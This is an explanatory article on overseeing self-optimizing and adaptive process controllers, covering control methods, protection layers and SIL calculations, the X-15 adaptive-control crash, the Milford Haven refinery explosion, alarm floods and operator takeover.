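# Oversight of self-optimizing controllers in automated factories and laboratories

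## What self-optimizing controllers change, and how plants are protected

A self-optimizing controller uses measurements of how a process responds to search for better settings by itself. These settings, also called process parameters, include temperatures, flows and valve positions. Traditionally, engineers and operators chose them, and simpler equipment held the process to them. In some chemical plants, cooling plants and automated laboratories, software now makes part of that choice, usually to save energy, raise the yield or reach a result in fewer experiments. A few of these controllers also keep changing their own decision rules while they run.

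Anyone who oversees a self-optimizing controller needs evidence that it will keep the process within safe limits. They also need alarms, shutdown systems and relief valves that work if the process exceeds those limits. Engineers developed these protections for controllers with fixed and fairly predictable behaviour, and a self-optimizing controller can invalidate their calculations even when the equipment stays the same.

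### From a heated tank to reinforcement learning

A tank of liquid has to stay at 60 °C and is heated by a steam coil inside it. A sensor measures the temperature. A controller compares the measurement with the desired value, the setpoint, and opens or closes the steam valve according to the difference, the error. The sensor registers the resulting change in temperature, and the cycle repeats. This feedback loop can correct for disturbances that nobody measures, such as a colder feed, because it reacts to their effect on the temperature. But heat takes time to reach the sensor, so a controller that reacts too strongly keeps adding steam after the liquid has received enough heat, then cuts back too far, and the temperature starts to swing.

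The usual controller in such a loop is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which adds up three terms:

valve opening = K_P × error + K_I × accumulated error + K_D × rate of change of the error

The three constants are the controller's gains, and choosing them is called tuning. Most controllers in the chemical industry are PID controllers, according to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), and most processes do not need the derivative term. PID works well because most plants run close to a steady state, where a simple linear description of the process is accurate enough. It does worse on strongly nonlinear processes that never reach a steady state.

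Model predictive control (MPC) uses an explicit mathematical model. At every step, a computer predicts how the temperature would develop under various sequences of valve movements and picks the sequence that best meets the controller's objective while staying within the limits. It carries out only the first movement, then repeats the calculation with a fresh measurement. Engineers can write a limit such as "stay below 80 °C" directly into the problem, but they have to build and maintain the model, and complicated processes can require too much computation.

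Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward or, equivalently, to minimize a penalty. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) explains it with a toy process that has only a few possible temperatures and concentrations. The command "high coolant" lowers the temperature from medium to low 90% of the time, and otherwise a disturbance keeps it at medium. After many trials, usually in a simulator, the software learns a policy, which is a rule that assigns a command to each state of the process. In practice the policy is often a neural network.

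Bayesian optimization chooses each next experiment using a statistical model that predicts results and their uncertainty. For the tank, it would try a few setpoints, fit a curve with error bands to the energy use at each, and then try a setpoint where the curve is low or the band is wide. Bloor and colleagues consider it suitable when the process settles much faster than prices or demand change, because each choice can then be made independently. When the process settles about as slowly as prices or demand change, each choice affects later options, and they prefer reinforcement learning.

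An optimizer can choose the temperature setpoint and leave the PID loop to hold the temperature there. Bloor and colleagues favour this arrangement for well-understood processes. They also describe a persistent gap between success in simulation and use in industry, though some learned controllers have been used in industry, including one on a distillation column at the Japanese company ENEOS Materials.

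### What changes, and what evidence it calls for

Engineers speak of "adaptive" or "learning" control for arrangements that need quite different tests.

Suppose an optimizer raises the tank's setpoint from 60 to 61 °C because the product forms faster there. It chose the new setting with the same rule as before, so the same measurements would lead to 61 °C again. A frozen model, which regulators also call static, is a trained model whose internal parameters no longer change in use. Its commands also vary from minute to minute while its decision rule stays the same. Engineers can test a controller with a fixed rule before installation, and the results remain valid as long as the plant doesn't change. The tests have to cover every setting the rule can produce, including combinations no operator has tried, and fixed limits outside the controller should bound the settings.

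Training with limits does not replace those tests. The standard method caps violations only on average over many runs, so a single run can still break the limit, as Bloor and colleagues point out. Old plant records do not help much either. Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new controller would have performed from data recorded under the old one. It weights each record by how likely the new controller would be to issue the same commands, relative to the old one. But most industrial controllers always give the same command in the same state. Wherever the new controller would have acted differently, the weight is zero, so the records contain no information about the effects of its different commands. Equipment also wears, so old data may no longer describe the plant accurately.

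A decision rule that adapts during operation is a harder case because tests before installation cannot cover versions of the rule that do not exist yet. An adaptive model, which regulators call a dynamic model, keeps learning from new data while in use. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the idea to 1957, when Drenick and Shahbender defined an adaptive control system as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. In the tank, software might raise K_P whenever the temperature responds sluggishly. *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025) uses a reinforcement-learning agent to adapt a PID controller.

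Before the controller runs, engineers can examine the procedure that will change its rule. They look for a proof that, given stated assumptions about the plant, the loop stays stable whatever parameters the procedure arrives at. Early adaptation procedures could go unstable, and from the mid-1960s control theorists developed a stability theory for them. Annaswamy and Fradkov recount that by the 1980s it was clear that disturbances and unmodelled plant behaviour could still make systems designed this way fail, and a second round of work on robustness followed. Many of the resulting guarantees are also asymptotic, meaning that they describe long-run behaviour and do not rule out early failures, such as a tank overheating on the first afternoon. *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again* (2019) therefore concentrates on guarantees that hold after a finite amount of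 data. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that ordinary training repeats its episodes, but in adaptive control "you get one go". So the safety case for an adapting controller has to include a proof with realistic assumptions, monitoring during operation to check that the assumptions still hold, and a fixed controller that can take over.

In offline retraining, engineers collect new data, train a new version of the controller away from the plant and install it in place of the old one. Each version is a different controller, so the old test results may not hold for it, even though offline retraining looks safer because the model is frozen between installations. *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* (2023) reports a simulation that tested two saved versions of one controller, before and after further training, from the same 10,000 starting states. The further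 training took place during simulated operation rather than offline. The earlier version failed in 7.91% of cases and the later one in 0.02%. Retraining could equally make a controller worse by that much, and only repeating the full test would reveal it. Retraining therefore belongs under change control, the rule that nobody alters a tested system before someone has documented and assessed the change and, if needed, repeated the tests.

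Some systems are hard to classify as either fixed or adapting. Bloor and colleagues describe a network that McClement and co-workers trained offline on many simulated processes and then used to tune controllers on new ones. The network can stay frozen while the control loop it tunes adapts. Bloor and colleagues also describe a controller for the acidity of open algae reactors that Gil and co-workers fine-tuned every day on the running process. Fully retesting each daily version before installing it hardly seems practical, so the evidence would have to resemble that for an adapting controller.

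### Layers of protection

A process plant relies on more than the controller for safety. The main standard here is IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its first edition (IEC, 2003) defined a protection layer as any independent mechanism that reduces risk by control, prevention or mitigation. If the tank were a closed vessel, overheating would raise the pressure until the wall gave way.

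Ordinary control comes first, and in a large plant it usually runs on a distributed control system (DCS), the computer system through which operators also act. If the temperature climbs anyway, an alarm sounds and an operator closes the steam valve by hand. Operators are not very reliable in this role. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), puts the typical chance that an operator fails to take the correct action at 1 in 10, and at 1 in 100 where design and training are exceptionally good.

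The next protection is the safety instrumented system, which has separate sensors, logic and valves whose only task is to bring the process to a safe state. Each of its jobs is called a safety function. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2008), an unaltered reprint of IEC's guidance to the standard, gives the example of closing a particular valve within five seconds when the pressure in a particular vessel reaches 100 bar. Plants also use interlocks, which are fixed rules in hardware or simple software that block an action or stop equipment when a limit is reached. The biggest difference between a safety instrumented system and a self-optimizing controller is that the safety system's limits and logic should not change during operation. The guidance recommends safeguards against unauthorized alterations.

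Last, a relief valve, which needs no software, opens under the pressure itself and releases the contents to a safe place. If the valve fails too, people can only limit the damage through evacuation and emergency response.

The layers add protection only if they fail separately. If the controller and the alarm share a temperature sensor, and the sensor sticks at 60 °C, the controller keeps heating and the alarm stays silent. For this reason, under the guidance, an alarm counts as reducing the demands on the safety system only if its sensor is not part of that system or of a control loop whose failure would cause the demand.

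IEC grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For functions that have to act only occasionally, the grade depends on the average probability that the function fails when the plant needs it:

| SIL | Average probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the function reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
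| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

SIL 4 is rare in process plants, and IEC advises owners to redesign the process before using it. For functions that work continuously or are needed more than about once a year, the grade depends instead on the rate of dangerous failures per hour. SIL 1 then means between one dangerous failure per million hours and one per 100,000 hours.

Ordinary control systems carry no SIL. Under clause 8.2.2 of the IEC standard's 2003 edition, a risk analysis may not assume a dangerous failure rate below 1 in 100,000 hours for a control system that does not conform to the standard. The limit is still in force. Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis and a long-standing contributor to the ISA 84 committee, which works on the standard, reads out the current wording on the company's podcast, and the number is the same. IEC (2026) still lists the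 2016 edition of the standard's first part, with a 2017 amendment.

One failure in 100,000 hours is one in about 11 years, which analysts round to 0.1 a year. This rate is the boundary of SIL 1 for continuous functions, so an owner who claims better performance is in effect claiming a SIL and has to build the loop to match. Marszal concedes that the limit is pessimistic about hardware, since it implies that a small plant with 100 loops would have ten dangerous failures a year. He defends it partly because people often change ordinary control loops without a formal change procedure. That argument is stronger for a controller that changes itself. The limit is not a guarantee, since a poor controller can cause trouble far more often than once in ten years. HSE treats direct process control by a learning system as novel and asks for a separate assessment of its risks. Other documents, such as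 ISO/IEC TS 22440, cover AI within safety functions.

### A worked calculation

Layer of protection analysis combines these elements. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) traces the method's first book, published in 2001, to a 1997 conference. According to teaching slides from Purdue University, the basic assumption is that an initiating event leads to an accident only if every independent layer fails. The analyst can then estimate the accident's frequency by multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by each layer's probability of failure.

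Suppose the tank's controller lets the temperature run away 0.1 times a year. The operator fails to respond to the alarm 1 time in 10, and the relief valve fails 1 time in 100. The owner accepts at most 5 ruptures in a million years of operation. Without a safety function, the expected frequency is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

or 100 in a million years. The safety function has to cut this by a factor of 20, so it may fail on at most 0.05 of the occasions when the plant needs it. That is SIL 1.

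Now the owner installs an optimizer that runs the tank hotter, closer to its limit. Excursions can become more frequent even if nothing breaks. If the temperature fluctuates around the setpoint with a standard deviation of 1 °C and the alarm is set at 64 °C, raising the setpoint from 60 to 61 °C shrinks the margin from four standard deviations to three. If the fluctuations are normally distributed, the temperature then spends about 43 times as long above the alarm point. Real disturbances seldom follow the normal curve that far from the mean, but a small increase in operating temperature still typically causes a large increase in the time spent above the alarm point.

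If the effect were more modest, and runaways increased tenfold to 1 a year, the frequency of rupture without a safety function would be 0.001 a year. To meet the target, the function's failure probability could be no higher than 0.005, which is SIL 2. The independent safety system already installed would therefore be inadequate, even though nobody had changed it. If it had only just met the target before, the expected frequency of rupture would now be 50 in a million years, ten times the target. Even the best SIL 1 function, with a failure probability of 0.01, would leave the frequency at twice the target.

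The optimizer can also make the alarm less effective by running the tank hotter, which leaves the operator less time between the alarm and the danger point. The figure of 1 in 10 applies only if the operator has enough time to act. If the operator could no longer help, the safety function would have to fail on no more than 0.0005 of the occasions when it is needed, which is SIL 3.

Practitioners do not take the absolute numbers in such analyses too literally. A paper from the consultancy Process Improvement Institute, *estimates of accident frequency per scenario and per site*, advises against believing the mathematics, because nobody can properly define the error bands at such low frequencies. *Applicability of LOPA Summation on Scenarios with Multiple Bpcs Failure* (2024) adds that summing many control-system failures can produce unrealistic totals. The comparison between before and after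 is more robust. If the relief valve's true failure rate is three times the assumed one, both answers are wrong by the same factor, and the safety function still has to become ten times as reliable.

IEC requires owners to check, during operation, whether demands on the safety functions come as often as the risk analysis assumed. The Bureau of Indian Standards text adds that a higher rate may call for a different SIL, and that uncontrolled modifications to the ordinary control system can cause this. In the example, though, such a check would be slow. The operator still stops nine runaways in ten, so the safety function would face one demand in ten years, and an owner who counted only its activations could wait ten years for the first sign of a change. It would be better to count the runaways that set off the alarm. The chance of two or more within two years is about 2% at the old rate and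 about 59% at the new one. Two such alarms in that time would be good reason to reopen the analysis, and a record of how close the temperature comes to the alarm point would give even earlier warning.

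## The X-15 crash of 1967 and the instability of adaptive control

The best-documented fatal accident involving a self-tuning controller was the crash of an X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, on 15 November 1967. The aircraft broke up over California, killing its pilot, Michael Adams of the US Air Force. The X-15's flight controller, the Honeywell MH-96, continually adjusted its own gain. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr et al., 2014) states that no other aerospace accident had killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

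The case matters for factories because the MH-96 controlled the X-15's tail surfaces much as an adaptive PID controller controls the steam valve of a heated tank. Valves and tail surfaces both have a limited range and speed of movement, and these limits played a large part in the crash. Unlike a plant, a diving aircraft cannot shut down, so the X-15 had less protection if its controller failed.

### How the MH-96 set its gain

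The X-15 climbed from dense air to near vacuum in a few minutes. A tail deflection that turns the aircraft sharply at low altitude does almost nothing at 250,000 feet, so no single gain suits both altitudes. The pilot selected the gains on two of the three X-15s, while the MH-96 controller, fitted only to the third, set them automatically.

It compared the aircraft's rate of rotation with the rate that a simple built-in model prescribed for the pilot's command, and moved the tail in proportion to the difference. A higher gain made the aircraft follow the model more closely, up to a critical gain at which the loop began to oscillate. As the staff of the Flight Research Center explain in NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 raised its gain until a small oscillation appeared and then kept the oscillation below a preset size. Dydek, Annaswamy and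 Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, write the signal that drove the adjustment as

y = |filtered control signal| − k_set

The filter passes only the frequencies where instability would first appear, and k_set is the largest acceptable oscillation. The gain rises while y is negative and falls while y is positive. This method needs no data on airspeed or air density, but it deliberately keeps the aircraft near the edge of instability and depends on detecting a small oscillation there.

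The adaptive controller worked well on most of its 65 flights. NASA considered the aircraft that carried it superior to the other two X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere, because the controller's high gain damped oscillations early in re-entry. The controller also compensated for so much that pilots missed familiar cues, such as the change in trim when the landing gear came out, and they generally did not notice when electronic components failed.

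On two earlier flights, though, the aircraft had briefly become uncontrollable in roll, and NASA's engineers traced the problem to saturation. An amplifier limited to 10 units of output passes a wobble of 1 unit around zero intact. If a command adds a steady 15 units, the output stays at 10 and the wobble disappears. In the MH-96, large or rapid commands masked the warning oscillation in this way, and the gain rose past its critical value. This made the loop unstable, and the oscillation grew until the actuators reached their maximum speed. The control surfaces then lagged behind their commands, and their late corrections sustained the oscillation instead of damping it. Because the X-15 used the same surfaces for pitch and roll, saturation in one axis could also remove control in the other.

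### Flight 3-65

Barshi, Statler and Orr report in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* that Adams's X-15 dropped from a B-52 at 10:30:07 and that one minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of a wingtip experiment began to arc, disturbing the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. The experiment had flown before at lower altitudes without trouble, according to NASA (2015), and its designers did not know that the commercial motor contained a high-voltage component.

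Warning lights came on, and Adams switched his attitude indicator to a second mode that pilots seldom used. During a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, the aircraft began to drift off its heading. When it peaked at 266,000 feet, it was pointing 15 degrees to the right, and it soon began drifting again. At 10:34:01 he radioed that he was in a spin.

Adams recovered from the spin at 10:34:30, and the aircraft entered an upside-down dive from 118,000 feet. According to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, this was high enough for a good chance of rolling upright and landing. Seven seconds after the spin ended, the MH-96 adaptive controller began to oscillate, driving the tail surfaces back and forth at their top speed of 26 degrees a second. The controller's gain had been high in the thin air above and needed to fall as the air rapidly thickened, but the oscillation prevented the gain changer from reducing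 it. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after the oscillation began, under vertical loads of more than 15 g.

### The controller and the other causes

The joint NASA and Air Force accident board attributed the heading error to distraction, a misread display and possible vertigo. It found that the electrical disturbance had degraded control and added to Adams's workload, and that the MH-96 had then caused the break-up. Its two major recommendations were to add a heading display to the control room and to screen pilots medically for vertigo. Neither concerned the controller, perhaps because the only X-15 that carried an MH-96 had been destroyed.

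Barshi and colleagues put less weight on the pilot's condition. They found no evidence that disorientation had impaired him during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres, though it may have done so later. They think he read the attitude indicator as if it were still in its normal mode, and NASA lists the instrument's lack of a mode indication as a primary contributing factor. They also think the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction. Instead, the flight controller told Adams that he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before Adams reported the spin.

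The pilot could also disconnect the MH-96. Adams was supposed to disengage it when he switched to manual control of the small steering rockets, and Barshi and colleagues conclude that he forgot. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation. But this safeguard relied on a pilot with failing instruments and an extremely high workload. People often take over from automation in such conditions, as the operators of the Milford Haven refinery did in 1994.

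The MH-96 controller therefore contributed little to the spin but was the main cause of the break-up. The emergency would probably not have happened without the arcing motor, but Adams had already survived the spin when the controller failed in a way that engineers had seen before.

Dydek and colleagues tested a different explanation in simulation. They modelled the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, 80 seconds into the flight. The simulated aircraft drifted by about 15 degrees and went into a spin, and its adaptive gains showed a limit cycle, an oscillation that neither dies out nor keeps growing. They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, which recovered from the same failure and completed the manoeuvre. They returned to the question in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010).

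The simulation is good evidence that a sudden loss of control effectiveness can defeat the MH-96, but weaker evidence of what happened on Adams's flight. The 80% figure is an assumption made without flight data, whereas Barshi and colleagues later worked with telemetry. The simulated aircraft never left its spin, so the simulation did not reach the phase in which the real one broke up. The modern controller's mathematics covers limits on how far a surface can move, but the X-15's surfaces had reached their limit on how fast they could move. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) later dealt with both limits in a simulated F-16. The earlier paper's claim that a modern controller would have made all 200 or so X-15 flights safe therefore goes well beyond the evidence.

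### Why a self-adjusting gain drifts

Slack in the control linkage, like saturation, could make the MH-96's gain go wrong. In tests on a ground simulator, NASA found that when the aircraft hardly moved, the slack absorbed the motion, so the warning oscillation did not appear and the gain drifted above its critical value. The aircraft shook when a disturbance took up the slack. In adaptive controllers generally, a setting can drift when the signals contain too little information about its correct value.

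The first widely used adjustment law was the MIT rule of 1958. It moves a parameter θ in whichever direction reduces the squared error e:

dθ/dt = −k × e × ∂e/∂θ

Annaswamy and Fradkov note that this can become unstable, especially if the lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter is long enough. The tank can illustrate one of the later laws that come with a stability proof, in a form adapted from *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013).

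Let x be the tank's deviation from its usual temperature, in °C, and u the heating effect of the steam, in °C per minute. Assume that the tank loses no heat, so that dx/dt = u. The controller applies u = −Kx + r, where K is its adjustable gain and r is a command to change the temperature. The desired behaviour is dx_m/dt = −x_m + r, which the tank would match exactly with K = 1. The error is e = x − x_m, and the adjustment law is

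dK/dt = γ × x × e

where γ sets the speed of adaptation. To prove stability, define a quantity that combines both kinds of error:

V = e²/2 + (K − 1)²/(2γ)

Inserting the equations gives dV/dt = −e². V can therefore never increase, so neither the temperature error nor the gain can grow without limit. But K does not appear on the right-hand side, so once the temperature error is zero, V stops changing even if the gain is still wrong.

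When the tank sits at its usual temperature, with r = 0 and x_m = 0, the law becomes dK/dt = γx², which is never negative. Any noise in the temperature reading therefore raises the gain, and nothing lowers it. If the reading fluctuates by 0.2 °C (root mean square) and γ is 0.05, the gain rises by 0.05 × 0.2² = 0.002 a minute, or 0.12 an hour.

This rise in gain is harmless in the idealized tank, where every positive gain is stable. But if the steam valve and the heating coil each respond with a lag of half a minute, which the design ignored, standard stability analysis gives an upper limit of K = 4. Starting from the correct value of 1, the gain reaches that limit after 3 / 0.12 = 25 hours, and probably a little sooner because the loop amplifies the noise as it nears instability. For most of a day, an engineer watching only the temperature would see it hold steady. At the limit, the temperature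 starts to swing, x² grows, and the gain rises even faster.

An informative enough command prevents this. If r sets the target 1 °C above the usual temperature, too high a gain leaves the tank visibly short of it, and the law lowers the gain. In the example, K then settles at about 1.04. Control theorists call a signal persistently exciting if it remains informative enough to identify the parameters. A constant command suffices for one parameter, but a controller with several needs commands that keep varying. Either way, someone has to disturb a process that was running well. The control theorist Alexander Feldbaum described this conflict in 1960. A controller of an uncertain system has to probe it to learn, but also has to act cautiously to keep it stable.

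Rohrs and colleagues showed in 1982 that a small modeling error can invalidate the stability proofs. Their counterexample was a simple process with a time constant of one second, plus a pair of lags roughly fifteen times faster that the controller's design left out. A small persistent disturbance could make the parameters drift until the loop became unstable, as in the tank. A command oscillating about 2.6 times a second could also make the loop unstable. At that frequency the combined lags delay the response by half a cycle, so the process moves opposite to the direction the adjustment law assumes. An informative command therefore doesn't protect the loop if the information comes at frequencies where the model is wrong.

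### Remedies

A dead zone stops the adaptation whenever the error is small enough to be noise. It prevents drift if the disturbance never exceeds the chosen threshold, but it also tolerates errors up to about that size. Real noise, however, seldom has a firm upper limit. In the tank, a dead zone of 0.6 °C with normally distributed noise would slow the drift by a factor of about 34, so the gain would reach its limit after five weeks instead of a day.

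Projection keeps the parameter within a range that engineers set in advance. Hussain and colleagues prove that the parameter then stays in range whatever the process does. They also prove that all signals in the loop remain bounded, for any command, if the neglected dynamics belong to a class that the loop can tolerate at the largest permitted gain. The Rohrs example belongs to this class. Control can still be inaccurate, however, and engineers have to choose the right range. For the tank, the upper limit must be above 1 for the controller to work, and below 4, a figure engineers can know only if they know something about the lags they left out. *Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust Rocket Development* (2017) reports that projection stopped the drift in experiments, but that no well-defined procedure exists for choosing the bound. Safe Bayesian optimization instead learns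 its limits from data, with a statistical margin.

Normalization divides the adjustment by a measure of signal size, so that a violent transient cannot throw the parameter far off. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) proves that the signals remain bounded, but the proof combines normalization with other safeguards and holds only if the neglected dynamics are below a certain size. Normalization alone would barely help the quiet tank, where the signals are small and the drift is slow.

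Leakage continually pulls the parameter back towards a default. If the tank's law included a pull of 0.01 × (K − 1) per minute, the gain would settle at 1.2. The pull also acts when the default is wrong, so the controller loses some accuracy in normal operation.

### How NASA tested a later adaptive controller

NASA's Space Launch System, the rocket for its Artemis Moon programme, has an adaptive component that borrows from the X-15. VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023), in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, describe a conventional controller whose output the adaptive part multiplies by a factor k. In simplified form,

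(1/c) × dk/dt = (tracking error term) − (oscillation term) − (k − 1)

where c sets the speed of adjustment. Poor tracking raises the factor, and oscillation lowers it, much as in the MH-96. The last term is leakage towards 1, at which the conventional controller acts alone. Fixed limits keep the factor between 0.5 and 2, and engineers can switch the adaptation off. They also made it a design principle never to raise the gain until the rocket starts to oscillate.

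Ordinary tests revealed little about this component because the conventional controller handled all the expected variations and the adaptive part hardly acted. So the engineers designed test cases to make it fail. In 2013 an F/A-18 jet imitated the rocket's slow response on 95 test trajectories, and in some further tests the adaptive part had to suppress a structural vibration that the team had deliberately made unstable. A two-year review then examined the controller at both gain limits and checked whether any variation between them could destabilize the rocket.

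The team proved stability for a modified version of the error and leakage terms but knew of no such proof for the oscillation term. For that term they used describing functions, an older approximate method for predicting when a nonlinear loop will oscillate. Jeb Orr, who worked on both the X-15 review and the new controller, told NASA that the same method had explained the X-15's limit cycle, and that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed it.

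On the uncrewed Artemis I launch of 16 November 2022, the factor stayed within 10% of 1, except in yaw during booster burnout, when the engineers had expected it to vary more. The flight supports their claim that the adaptation does no harm in normal conditions. Because no emergency occurred, the evidence that it would help in one still comes from simulations and the F/A-18 flights.

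## The Milford Haven refinery explosion of 1994 and the limits of operators

The Texaco refinery at Milford Haven, in Wales, exploded on 24 July 1994 even though its operators had about five hours to save it, whereas the X-15's pilot had only seconds to save his aircraft. No learning controller was involved, but the accident shows what people face when automation can no longer control a process plant and they have to take over. Self-optimizing controllers often rely on human takeover too. At ENEOS Materials, for instance, operators can switch the learned controller off.

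### Five hours of alarms

That morning an electrical storm disturbed several of the refinery's units, including the one that cracks heavy oil into lighter products. Liquid hydrocarbons then kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system indicated that it was open, according to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure relief system, the last layer of protection. From there it entered the pipes that lead to the flare, which could not handle so much liquid, and one broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, and the cloud exploded at 13:23. The explosion and fires injured 26 people, none of them seriously, and caused about £48 million of damage.

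The staff had faced "a barrage of alarms for five hours", according to HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*. In the last 11 minutes there were 275, or one every 2.4 seconds. To find the fault, someone had to notice that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it, but the control panel graphics gave no proper overview of the process. HSE also criticized poor maintenance, a plant modification that nobody had fully assessed, and the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

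HSE recommended that plants limit alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor and make the safety-critical ones easy to distinguish. It also recommended that displays summarize the state of the whole process, including, where appropriate, a balance of what flows in and out. Staff should train for stressful conditions and have clear guidance on when to shut down. Above all, the ultimate safety of a plant should not depend on an operator's response to a control-system alarm.

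British inspectors still limit how much risk reduction an owner can claim for an operator's response to an alarm. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm that reduces the risk of a major accident by a factor of up to 10 needs special management. If the owner claims a larger factor, the alarm, the operator and the equipment the operator uses together count as a safety instrumented system and must meet the standard for one.

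### Alarm floods

An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from the Safety Centre of Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of the threshold. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion at Milford Haven, alarms arrived at 25 times the rate that starts a flood. According to HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing note for the oil and gas industry, operators who face as few as ten alarms a minute quickly abandon the alarm list and look for the problem in some other way.

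EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, first published its guide to alarm systems, EEMUA 191, in 1999. EEMUA (2024) is the fourth edition. The International Society of Automation (ISA) and IEC have their own standards, ISA 18.2 and IEC 62682. The targets in all three largely agree. Each operator should receive about one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation, and no more than about ten in ten minutes after an upset. The plant should spend less than 1% of its time in an alarm flood, and only about 5% of alarms should have high priority.

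The targets are based on the work each alarm requires. *Evaluating alarm system performance in a multi operator control room*, by the safety consultancy exida, quotes the ISA standard to explain that an operator has to detect the alarm, diagnose the situation, correct it and check that the correction worked. The IChemE Safety Centre allows about ten minutes for this. At that pace, the last 275 alarms at Milford Haven would have taken one person almost 46 hours.

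A low average alarm rate can hide a flood of alarms. A plant that had 275 alarms in 11 minutes and then none for two days would still meet the target for normal operation. Companies usually start by reviewing their alarms and removing the unnecessary ones, which lowers the average. According to a post on the ISA blog, this does not help operators in an upset unless the plant also controls its alarm floods, which many plants still struggle to do. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* recounts that investigators once counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia.

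A self-optimizing controller could make alarm floods worse. If it moves several variables close to their limits, one disturbance can push all of them past their alarm points at once. Alarm points chosen for the old settings may also sound during normal operation, and operators then learn to ignore them. An owner who installs an optimizer should review the alarms as part of the same change and test how many a typical upset sets off.

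### The ironies of automation

Fewer alarms would not solve the whole problem. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automation itself makes operators less able to take over. She described a designer who considers operators unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. They also have to watch the automation and step in when it fails.

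Taking manual control requires skill that fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate. After months of watching a screen, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Something is usually wrong with the plant when an operator has to take over, so the task requires more skill than usual. If the operator's corrections fail, it is also hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or the corrections were poor.

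Operators also need current knowledge of the process. Bainbridge observed that those who ran plants by hand might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly from an automatic controller has no time to do this. Watching the screens does not fully replace this preparation, since studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens.

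Bainbridge's argument about checking decisions applies most directly to self-optimizing controllers. A plant installs a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person can, and do so faster. The operator therefore cannot verify its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge wrote that if the plant automated a decision because human judgement was inadequate for it, the person who has to judge the result has "an impossible task". A controller that changes its own rules makes this harder, since operators cannot rely on what they previously learned about its behaviour.

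Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, as the MH-96 did with failed electronics. In the heated tank, a controller can hold 60 °C while scale builds up on the coil by opening the steam valve further each week. The temperature starts to fall only after the valve is fully open. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual valve movements like these and to fail obviously.

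### Experiments on taking over

Bainbridge reasoned from earlier studies and did not run an experiment. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) had 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, deal with three faults on a simulated formaldehyde plant. They analysed data from 87 of them. In the easiest scenario, the automatic pressure control of a methanol tank failed, and participants had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In the hardest, a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor during an alarm flood. Participants had to keep the temperature down for 18 minutes, the time a colleague in the field was expected to need to repair the cooling system.

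The participants were in four groups. The first had a basic alarm system and paper procedures. The second had prioritized alarms, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth also had AI software that detected the fault early and recommended recovery steps. In the two easier scenarios, the fourth group reacted and recovered faster than the third. In the flood, the only significant difference between them was that the fourth group acknowledged more alarms.

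Amazu and colleagues fitted two statistical models to the results. For the scenario with the flood, these estimated the following chances of success:

| Support | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Basic alarms, paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
| Prioritized alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| Prioritized alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| The same, with AI advice | 31% | 45% |

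The group with AI advice ranks third in one model and first in the other. This is probably partly because the logistic regression has a single coefficient for the type of support, which favours the same ranking in every scenario. The Bayesian network allows the ranking to differ between scenarios, but it was fitted to data from only 21 to 23 people per group. The study therefore cannot establish whether AI advice helps or harms in a flood. Both models put the chance of success near or below one half for every type of support.

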